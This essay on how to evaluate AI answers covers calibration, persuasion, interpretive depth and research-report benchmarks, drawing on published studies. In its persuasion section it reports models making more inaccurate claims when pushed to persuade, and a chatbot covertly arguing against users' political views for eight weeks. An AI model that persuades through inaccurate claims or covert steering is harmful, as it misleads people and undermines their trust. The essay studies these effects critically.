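Comprehension questions are the simplest test. The tester should include some that readers can't answer by copying a phrase, such as what the theory of shared responsibility in C doesn't explain well (Vienna's decision to go ahead). Some people should answer without reading the text, to show how much readers could have answered from what they already knew. The tester should mark comprehension and truth separately, because a reader of B who replies that Russia attacked first has understood B but is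 wrong about 1914.

Asking readers to restate the answer in their own words can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about. Mary's mistake over the coq au vin would become clear when she explained the menu to a friend. But someone has to grade the restatements, and some people understand more than they can put into words.

A third measure is the quality of the decisions readers make after reading the answer. If 60% of people choose well without the answer and 75% choose well with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. The tester needs both figures because 75% alone could reflect an easy decision. The helpfulness score in CONNER, the grading guide in *Beyond Factuality*, uses a similar idea but replaces the reader with a computer system. Decisions can turn out well by luck, so the tester needs many of them.

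The fourth measure is whether readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One group of readers sees all the answers written confidently, and another sees the same answers with uncertainty stated where the model's confidence is low.

| | Right answers (70) | Wrong answers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident style, accepted | 63 | 24 |
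| Confident style, rejected | 7 | 6 |
| Style with doubts, accepted | 56 | 12 |
| Style with doubts, rejected | 14 | 18 |

Readers of the confident style accept 63 of the 70 right answers (90%) but reject only 6 of the 30 wrong ones (20%). The average of the two rates is 0.55, and someone who accepted everything, or decided by tossing a coin, would score 0.50. Readers of answers that include doubts accept 80% of the right answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones, for an average of 0.70.

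The confident style is more persuasive. Readers accept 87 of its answers, compared with 68 of the answers that express doubts. But they judge only 69 of the confident answers correctly, accepting 63 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. That is one fewer than if they had accepted everything. Readers of the answers with doubts judge 74 correctly.

Which style is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the model is right. When the model states its doubts, readers accept 12 fewer wrong answers but reject 7 more right ones. Stating doubts is therefore better unless rejecting a right answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If the rates of both mistakes stay the same and the two do equal harm, the confident style is better once the model is right more than 80% of the time.

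### Readers' confidence in a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran a version of the fourth test with 301 readers in the United States. Each reader saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The readers could not see the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true.

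Because the readers gave probabilities instead of simply accepting or rejecting answers, the measure here is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If readers could only accept or reject, and ties counted as half, the AUC would equal the average in the invented example. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' confidence scored about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, not much better than guessing.

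Readers were also badly calibrated. To measure this, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by how confident people were in them and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, that set is off by 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

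ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

The readers' error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how much confidence the model's answers expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People had less confidence in answers that expressed more doubt. They had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

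The long explanations made people more confident without giving them a better reason to be, so a fuller explanation is not necessarily a more effective one. These explanations were not excessively long, typically between 64 and 115 words depending on the model.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence worked better. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the explanation happened to sound uncertain when the model's confidence was low, or confident when it was high. Readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

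Participants' decisions did not improve. After estimating how likely the model was to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, they chose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to do better, so a good warning could help them recognize a doubtful answer but not find the right one. Outside the experiment, a reader could look the question up or ask an expert, and the same warning might lead to a better decision.

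All three models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half to two-thirds of the time. People using a current model on ordinary questions would see fewer wrong answers. The limit on how well a model can signal to readers which answers are doubtful seems more likely to last. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUCs for models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In that range, the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap so much that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding over half of the correct ones too.

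### Persuasion and accuracy

Political persuasion is a good test of whether answers that influence readers are also true, because researchers can measure changes in opinion and check the claims separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them.

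Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most successful of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on moral appeals or careful questions about people's own experiences did worse than that basic instruction. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

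When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

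It doesn't follow that false claims persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to make many factual claims runs short of accurate ones, and its audience doesn't penalise the inaccurate ones.

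A later set of experiments supports this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid skilled people to compete with AI in typed conversations. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

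Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the audience's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A tester who measured efficacy by asking people how much they had learned would therefore credit both equally, as would developers who trained a model on people's approval.

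Hackenburg and colleagues also measured action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p. However, the size of a donation doesn't show whether donors understood what their money would do. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

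These experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that nobody had asked for. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

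The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. That is about 1 percentage point versus 21 in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more discussion. But people whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded. The covert conversations typically contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark may be less persuasive than a sustained argument.

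So the large effects in the other experiments show what a persuasive conversation can do once it is under way, but they are a poor guide to how much a chatbot changes minds in ordinary use. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did, but covertness made them slightly more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. In Habermas's terms, they had begun to doubt its sincerity without being able to ask about it.

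The open conversation also shows why a change of opinion is weak evidence of anything else. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, and it moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. If either side was right to begin with, the same technique moved some people away from the right view. (If the best view lies somewhere in the middle, it may have helped both, but only because the researchers chose that direction.)

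### From an effect on readers to a merit of the answer

When an answer "worked", a high proportion of readers accepted it. In an answer meant to inform, that is a merit only if readers understood what they accepted and what they took from it was true, or close enough to the truth for their purpose. The fish reply meets the first condition but not the second.

Even both together can come about by luck. Someone who believes everything they read will understand and accept some true answers, and on those occasions nothing visible separates them from a careful reader. The difference appears only over many answers, when some are wrong. A tester therefore needs

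P(reader accepts | answer is right) − P(reader accepts | answer is wrong).

In the invented example, this difference is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the confident style and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the style with doubts. It also determines how well acceptance indicates that an answer is true. Overall, 70% of the answers are right, but among those that readers accept, 72% are right in the confident style and 82% in the style with doubts.

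Readers can do well without this skill if the model is accurate enough. If 99% of its answers were right, someone who accepted everything would be right 99% of the time, while readers who rejected a fifth of the right answers would judge only about 80% correctly. This is a reason to keep improving accuracy. But the reader who accepted everything would have done equally well with the bare answers and no explanation, so the way the model presented its answers contributed nothing to that result.

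The difference is easiest to measure with pairs of answers. A tester could write a second version of B that replaces the invasion with Russia's mobilisation and corrects the explanation to match, then give each version to different readers. If both groups were equally convinced, B's clear prose would deserve credit for being easy to follow but not for helping readers judge what happened in 1914. A version that gave its sources might help them more, if they had time to check those sources.

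## Interpretive depth in explanations and readings

*The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) uses the example of a castle to illustrate the distinction between explanation and understanding, which goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. Explaining the castle means saying how masons built it and what they made it from, while understanding it means being able to say why its owner wanted a castle in that place at that time.

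Interpretive depth includes something like both explanatory depth and depth of reading. Explanatory depth is how much an answer shows about what a result depended on. Depth of reading is how well an answer uses context, and the relation of details to the whole, to support a view of what something meant. The two overlap. For example, saying that a castle's owner chose its hill because a border ran below it explains the owner's purpose, but it also identifies a cause, since the castle would have stood elsewhere if the border had been different.

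Demichelis doubts that machines understand anything, because understanding comes with a feeling, the "Eureka!" moment, that a computer cannot have. That may be right, but it doesn't help a grader, who sees only the answer. The feeling is also an unreliable sign of understanding in people. A reader of answer B may well think "so that's why", even though Russia had not invaded Austria-Hungary when Germany declared war.

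### What would have happened otherwise

In a 2003 paper on explanatory depth, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward proposed that an explanation is deeper the more "what if things had been different?" questions it can answer. These questions are about what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

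Write Q(E) for the set of what-if questions that an explanation E answers correctly. In a simplified version of the proposal, E₁ is deeper than E₂ if

Q(E₂) ⊂ Q(E₁),

which means that E₁ answers everything E₂ answers and something more. If each answers questions that the other can't, this rule doesn't rank them.

The ideal gas law correctly says what would happen to nitrogen at ordinary pressure if we heated it. Van der Waals's equation,

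(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds one term for the attraction between molecules and another for the room they take up. At a thousand atmospheres, where the ideal law fails badly, van der Waals's equation comes within about fifteen per cent of the real volume. It gives usable answers over a wider range of pressures, so it is the deeper explanation.

Answer A, the list of dates, doesn't answer any what-if questions about 1914. B implies that Germany would have had no ally to defend if Russia had not attacked, but Germany declared war before any Russian attack. C suggests that Vienna might have held back if Berlin had refused its support on 5–6 July, and that the war might have stayed in the Balkans if Russia had not mobilised first. Historians can't test these claims directly and can only look for evidence, such as what ministers in Vienna said they would do without German backing.

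This kind of depth has truth built into it. If wrong answers counted, a model could make an explanation deeper by inventing causes.

### Parts, wholes and winks

On 25 July 1914 Serbia replied to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum. The reply was conciliatory in tone and appeared to accept most of the demands, but Serbia refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil. Kaiser Wilhelm II read the reply three days later and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark reads it as a politely worded rejection, because so many of the acceptances came with conditions.

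Choosing between these readings means going back and forth between the details and the whole. A condition looks like legal caution if we read the whole reply as a surrender, and like an escape route if we read it as a refusal. But our reading of the whole also depends on how we read the conditions, a mutual dependence called the hermeneutic circle. Razeghi's *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* traces the name to lectures that the classical scholar August Boeckh gave in 1809, and credits the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher with developing the idea.

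In *Truth and Method* (1960), the best-known modern account of the hermeneutic circle, Hans-Georg Gadamer held that readers always start with expectations from their own time and place. A good reader revises them to fit the text. Gadamer called the result a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook and the text's come together. The circle is harmless as long as a detail in the text can overturn the reader's first guess.

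Context can help too. Serbia ordered its army to mobilise the same afternoon, before handing over the reply. That supports Clark's reading, since it suggests Belgrade expected Vienna to reject the reply, although a government hoping for peace might also have mobilised as a precaution.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called this use of context "thick description", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, two boys quickly close their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy does the same to make fun of the second boy's clumsy wink. A thin description would be that each boy closed his right eye. A thick description includes what each boy was doing, which depends on what winks mean where he lives. A list of the demands that Serbia accepted is a thin description of the reply. Clark's account, in which Serbia wrote the reply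 more for its friends than for Vienna, is a thick description that readers can dispute.

### Length, difficulty and hedging

Graders can easily mistake three other features of an answer for depth.

The most obvious is length. If we added thirty more dates to A, it would be several times as long, but readers still couldn't learn from it what would have happened if any of those events had gone differently. Readers seem to give credit for length, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

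Difficulty is also distinct from depth. "The conflagration eventuated from a concatenation of systemic antagonisms" is hard to read, but it means only that the war had several causes. C is also hard to read, but we could simplify it without losing depth: "Germany promised its support before Austria-Hungary wrote the ultimatum. Without that promise, Vienna might not have risked a war. But Russia's decision to mobilise helped turn a local war into a general one."

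Hedging can look like depth because careful scholars hedge. For example, "Some historians might argue that Germany bears a degree of responsibility, although other factors may also have mattered" acknowledges disagreement but makes no definite claim, so no evidence could count against it. In a useful hedge, the writer states what the doubt depends on, as in "This reading fails if Vienna had already decided to attack before it heard from Berlin."

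### A programme for judging interpretation

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) want testers to use ideas like Gadamer's when they evaluate AI. The group, more than thirty researchers from the humanities and computing, identifies three problems that any evaluation of a model's cultural output must address.

- **Situatedness:** Meaning depends on context. A reader of *Huckleberry Finn* today stands in a different relation to the book from a reader in nineteenth-century America. An answer should therefore make clear whose point of view it takes.
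- **Plurality:** Several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities make sense of the world in different ways. What looks like bias to one community may be part of what another values.
- **Ambiguity:** Interpretations conflict, and it isn't always a good idea to settle the conflict. A translation program has to decide whether "light" refers to brightness or weight, but a poem may be better for keeping both.

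They then propose three principles for evaluation, which we can apply to the Serbian reply. Evaluation should be iterative, so a tester would ask a model for its reading, mention the mobilisation, and see whether the reading changed. It should include people, so the tester would also study how a student and the model interpret the document together. It should measure cultural context as well as output, so the tester would ask whether the answer suits its setting, such as a classroom in Belgrade or Vienna.

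Kommers and colleagues point to existing tests that do some of this. In one, chatbots showed certain human-like behaviours, such as building a relationship with the user, only after several turns of conversation. This is good evidence for iterative evaluation, because a test with one question per conversation would have missed these behaviours.

Kommers and colleagues propose three principles but provide no scoring procedure and no results, so nobody knows whether two graders who followed the principles would reach the same verdict, or whether models that did well would give better readings.

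Some of their claims also go too far. They compare sorting a model's outputs into right and wrong with asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. That comparison may suit a poem, but B is wrong about the invasion. They also describe attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, as the hermeneutic circle, but the analogy is loose. In most models that write text, the internal representation of each word draws only on the words before it, so later words cannot revise it. A person, however, can go back and reinterpret the acceptances after reading Serbia's refusal.

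### What rules a reading out

If several readings can be valid, graders need a way to tell when a model is defending an invalid one. Kommers and colleagues want graders to assess whether an interpretation is legitimate in its context, but they don't say what would make one illegitimate. Having a context isn't enough, since a conspiracy theorist's interpretation has one too.

In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the literary critic E. D. Hirsch distinguished a text's meaning, which is what the author meant by the words and does not change, from its significance, which is its relation to a reader's own concerns and changes all the time. Kommers and colleagues hold that the meaning of *Huckleberry Finn* shifts with its readers, whereas Hirsch would have said that only its significance does.

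One of Hirsch's examples is a short poem by William Wordsworth about a girl who has died and is now "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees". Cleanth Brooks found horror in these lines because the girl has become a lifeless object, while F. W. Bateson found consolation because she has joined the life of nature. Hirsch pointed out that both readings make the poem's words fit together, so coherence could not decide between them. He preferred Bateson's because Wordsworth, when he wrote the poem, tended to think of rocks and trees as alive.

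That makes Bateson's reading more probable but not certain, since a poet can depart from habit. Intentions are even harder to establish for a document like the Serbian reply, because several ministers worked on it and may have wanted it for different reasons. Hirsch's test is also easier to apply to texts a model reads than to texts it writes, because a model may not mean anything by its words.

In *The Limits of Interpretation* (1990) and lectures from the same year, Umberto Eco judged readings by the text instead of the author. A guess about one passage is acceptable if the rest of the text supports it, but not if another passage contradicts it. Readers also have to use the meanings words had when the text was written. When Wordsworth wrote that "A poet could not but be gay", "gay" had no sexual meaning, so a reading that depends on one is wrong whatever Wordsworth privately felt.

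Eco thought we could recognise bad readings without having a rule for finding the best one. The claim that Serbia accepted every demand is one such bad reading, because Serbia refused one of them in its reply. Choosing between the Kaiser's reading and Clark's is harder, and depends partly on evidence from outside the document, such as the mobilisation order.

Razeghi adds rules for answers that offer several readings. Two readings count as different only if they reach different conclusions, rest on different evidence or make different assumptions. For each reading, the answer must cite evidence or state the extra assumption the reading needs. Otherwise, it should label the reading a hypothesis. Under these rules, a model gets no credit for rewording one reading three times. C's two readings count as different, but C would have to cite its sources.

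Testers can write multiple-choice questions about interpretation if some readings are plainly worse than others. *KRISTEVA* (2025) contains 1,331 such questions on close reading, the detailed study of how a text's wording supports an interpretation. The questions come from college exam data and follow a method for teaching close reading at the University of Texas at Austin. Models at the time answered between 49.7% and 69.7% of the questions correctly and did worse than experienced human readers on ten of the eleven tasks.

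This format tests whether a model can recognise a good reading next to weaker ones, but not whether it could have found that reading itself or defended it against a rival as strong as Clark's is to the Kaiser's.

### Scores for depth in research reports

Most attempts to score depth in longer answers involve deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields and scores the reports on four dimensions. One is insight or depth, defined as deeply analysing "causes, impacts, and trends" and providing valuable insights.

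A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first writes detailed criteria for each task. It then marks the report and a reference report against them, and the final score is

report's marks / (report's marks + reference's marks).

A score of 50 out of 100 therefore means the report is as good as the reference, and a score of 45 means it received about 82% of the reference's marks. On depth, Google's Gemini agent scored 48.5, OpenAI's 45.3, Perplexity's 39.4 and Grok's 35.4. Gemini's agent also wrote the reference reports, so a report that was deep in a different way may have been at a disadvantage.

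Du and colleagues checked the judge against human experts, but they compared overall scores, which doesn't show that the judge's depth scores in particular match the experts'. In their separate citation check, the cited pages supported 90% of Perplexity's statements, compared with 81% of Gemini's and 78% of OpenAI's, the two agents with the highest depth scores. A judge that treated B's invasion as fact could give B good marks for analysing causes. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds checklists to these tasks and argues that a score for the final report doesn't adequately measure how well the agent searched and reasoned.

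Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, rely on people to decide what a good report should contain. They collected 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written and reviewed by people with a strong background in science or technology, though not necessarily by specialists in each subject. Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and +5, and a model judge gives it a mark m of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if the report partly meets it and 0 if not. The score is

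S = Σ wm / Σ (positive w).

Here is an invented rubric for the three answers about 1914:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a reason why a Balkan war became a general one | +5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighs two readings of the evidence | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blames the war on an event that never happened | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the negative criterion, B would score 5/8, or about 0.63. With it, B loses all those points, which seems right because its explanation depends on the invasion. But the person who writes the rubric has to foresee that kind of mistake.

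Gemini's agent scored highest, at 67.7%. Reports rarely failed on clear writing or on points the question explicitly asked for. Between 45% and 50% of the failures involved either synthesis (connecting sources rather than just listing what they say) or points that a well-informed reader would expect without having to ask. Synthesis is close to depth, but the unstated points are closer to completeness, since a report on a medical treatment can mention side effects without explaining them.

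Longer reports scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports contain more of what the criteria require, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias towards length. Ruling it out would require varying a report's length while keeping its information the same. The rubrics also give no credit for a good reading that their writers didn't think of.

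Two tests from 2026 are attempts to define depth more exactly. DeepResearch Bench II, as Jing (2026) describes it in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, takes facts and inferences from experts' survey articles, and withholds some of those articles from the agents so that they cannot copy the analysis. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure depth by how far a report follows a chain of related topics. They build a tree by starting from a Wikipedia article and following its links for up to three steps. Each of their 144 research tasks covers ten branches of a tree, and each link becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two topics. That makes 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

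A report scores high on breadth by covering many branches and high on depth by following some of them a long way. If it skips a link partway along a chain, it gets less credit for the links after it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest depth score, 61.9%, ahead of o3 Deep Research with 54.3%. All 16 systems scored higher on depth than on breadth, but this doesn't show that they are better at depth, because the depth formula gives more weight to the branches a report covers best.

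Huang and colleagues measure something closer to detail than to explanatory depth or depth of reading. A report on the war could go from the assassination to Gavrilo Princip, the assassin, and then to his movement, Young Bosnia, but leave out whether the war would have happened without any of them. The agents also see only the research question, so a report gets no credit for depth outside the ten branches.

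None of these tests specifically scores answers to what-if questions. After an agent had written its report, a tester could ask it whether Germany would still have declared war on Russia if Russia had not mobilised. Historians could then grade the answer on its evidence, and padding the report with detail would not raise the grade.

### When a reading counts as established

Suppose a model writes a history of July 1914 in which every citation is genuine and every cited page supports the sentence attached to it. But its main conclusion about what caused the war only repeats one historian's view, and the history omits the documents that count against that view. Jing uses a similar example to show that a report can pass every check of its facts, citations and structure even though nobody has interpreted the evidence. Jing uses the term "interpretive appearance" for text that looks like a finished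 interpretation but doesn't let readers trace how the sources and the counterevidence shaped it.

Jing mainly worries that people will use a narrow test result to support a broad claim. Suppose a company advertised Claude Opus 5 as a deep interpreter of history because it scored 61.9% on Huang and colleagues' test. This would be what Jing calls "standing substitution", because it meets five conditions. The score is genuine, the advertisement claims more than the score shows, the score is the main support for the claim, the company has added no new evidence, and the limits of the test no longer restrict what the company says. Jing suggests restoring those limits to see whether the claim must be narrowed. Here it would be narrowed to how many linked Wikipedia topics the model's reports covered.

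People can also legitimately make a stronger claim. For example, a historian might take the model's reading as a lead, check the original documents, address the evidence against it and publish the argument. The reading would then rest on the historian's work rather than the model's score.

Jing asks for five things to be public:

- which sources the author used, in which versions, and whether other people can get at them;
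- which statements are facts, which are the system's output and which are a researcher's interpretation;
- a working procedure for downgrading or withdrawing the conclusion;
- the standards used to evaluate it, with a record of any changes;
- who made the judgment, who will explain it and who can withdraw it.

A signature is not enough for the last of these requirements if the person who signed can't give the reasons or change the conclusion. A paragraph about limitations is also not enough if the title and abstract don't reflect it. Jing accepts that an interpretation can meet all five requirements and still be false. They only make it more likely that somebody will find and correct the mistake.

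Razeghi reaches a similar view by considering the people who use a model's output, and treats a model's reading as only a candidate until a person adopts it. Before a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as one with legal or medical consequences, Razeghi argues that people should work through several readings with the system, record what each one assumes, compare the evidence, and choose one. The record should keep the disagreements and name the person who authorised the choice. Razeghi wants to prevent "authority laundering", in which an institution presents a model's output as neutral expertise and nobody answers for the values and assumptions built into it.

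Razeghi reserves understanding and responsibility for people, but Jing sees no reason to reject an interpretation just because a machine took part. Jing would accept a system of people and machines that kept proper records, let new evidence change its standards and bore the consequences of its judgments. The disagreement may make little practical difference at present, because it is hard to see how a model could bear the consequences of a retraction.

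Both proposals are conceptual, and neither Jing nor Razeghi has tested whether such records lead to better interpretations. Jing also notes that a language model can produce drafts, comments and a revision history as easily as the final text, so a record the model wrote may be part of the appearance of depth. Razeghi's rules partly address this by requiring each criticism the model makes of its own draft to cite a specific passage that a reviewer can check. A reviewer could also introduce evidence from outside the record, such as the Serbian mobilisation order, and see whether the conclusion changes and who takes responsibility for changing it.

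## Combining the criteria in one verdict

Someone who has scored several answers for accuracy, coherence, efficacy and depth may still have to pick one. To do that, they need a rule for combining the scores, and two reasonable rules can lead to different choices.

The fullest early attempt at such a rule is CONNER, which Liang Chen, Yang Deng and colleagues built for *Beyond Factuality* in 2023. The models they tested are long obsolete, but their conclusion that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes is still worth examining closely because it seems to favour answers like B.

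### CONNER's six scores

Chen and colleagues studied systems that answer questions in two steps. First the system retrieves a passage from Wikipedia or has a language model write one. Then another model, the reader, answers the question using that passage. Their evaluation framework, CONNER, scores the passage for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness, and scores its effect on the reader for helpfulness and validity.

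To score factuality, a program looks up evidence for each sentence and estimates how well the best evidence supports it. In Chen and colleagues' version, the whole text gets the score of its weakest sentence. A model trained to match texts to search queries scores relevance.

Coherence has two parts. One is the cohesion of the individual sentences,

cohesion = (1/m) Σ 1/PPL(sentence),

where m is the number of sentences and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds the words to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words, so that sentence scores 0.05. The other part is paragraph coherence, which comes from a discourse-coherence model. Both parts concern textual coherence, and neither checks whether the claims agree.

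Informativeness is meant to capture how much the text adds to what a model already knows:

informativeness = 1 − exp[(1/M) Σ ln P(word | earlier words, question)],

where M is the number of words or word fragments. The second term is an average of the probabilities that a model gives to the words, so a surprising text gets a high score. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of the United States: "Washington" would score low and "Chicago" high. They don't treat this as a problem, but it is one, since false statements are often surprising. The formula is also close to the reverse of the one for cohesion. For a single sentence, if we ignore the question, the two scores add up to exactly 1.

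Helpfulness compares how well the reader predicts the correct answer after reading the text with how well it does after reading irrelevant texts:

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − loss with the text / average loss with irrelevant texts).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is 1/2 with the text and 1/16 with irrelevant texts, the losses are 1 and 4 in base 2, and the text scores 0.75. Validity is whether the reader's answer is correct.

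To choose between texts, Chen and colleagues add up the four text scores:

Q = γ₁ × factuality + γ₂ × relevance + γ₃ × paragraph coherence + γ₄ × informativeness.

The formula doesn't specify the weights γ. Suppose they are all equal, and a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.9 and "Chicago" 0.001. If the two answers are equally relevant and coherent, "Washington" gets 1 for factuality and 0.1 for informativeness, while "Chicago" gets 0 for factuality and 0.999 for informativeness, so the false answer scores only about 0.1 lower overall.

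Choosing texts by the sum of their scores helped a little in practice. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write five texts per question and kept the one with the highest total. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but validity rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%, which would be about four more correct answers in 500 questions.

### Whether relevance mattered more than factuality

The main test used 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. These are the results for retrieved passages and for texts that three models wrote without seeing examples:

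| Source of the text | Factually consistent | Relevance | Paragraph coherence | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from Wikipedia | 97.78% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 36.86% |
| LLaMA | 94.20% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 42.00% |
| ChatGPT | 83.63% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 43.35% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 32.47% |

The retrieved passages were the most factual, yet they led to fewer correct answers than ChatGPT's texts did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the passages being less relevant and coherent. However, LLaMA's texts were slightly less relevant than the passages and still led to more correct answers, while FLAN-T5's were more coherent than the passages and led to the fewest. In a second test, on conversations about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT's texts led to fewer valid answers than the retrieved passages did (59.76% against 61.52%).

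Comparing four sources can't settle the question, because the sources differ in many ways at once. Comparing texts from the same kind of source, to see which ones led to valid answers, is more informative. Chen and colleagues report this comparison as a rank correlation (Somers' D). An asterisk marks the results they found statistically significant.

| Texts | Factuality | Relevance | Sentence cohesion | Paragraph coherence | Informativeness |
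|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, questions | 0.04 | 0.19* | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Model-written, questions | 0.15* | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Retrieved, conversations | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.13* | −0.12* | −0.13* |
| Model-written, conversations | 0.24* | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

For model-written text, factuality is the only score with a significant correlation in either test. Paragraph coherence has no positive correlation in any row. The original conclusion gets slightly more support from ChatGPT's answers to questions alone, where relevance (0.13) and paragraph coherence (0.09) correlated positively with validity, though less strongly than factuality (0.22). For FLAN-T5, more relevant and more coherent texts were associated with worse answers.

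Relevance did matter for the retrieved passages on questions. But nearly all of those passages were factual, so factuality hardly varied and could not have explained much. This does not show that factuality is unimportant. Chen and colleagues partly concede this in the body of their paper, where they write that factual errors did hold back the model-written texts.

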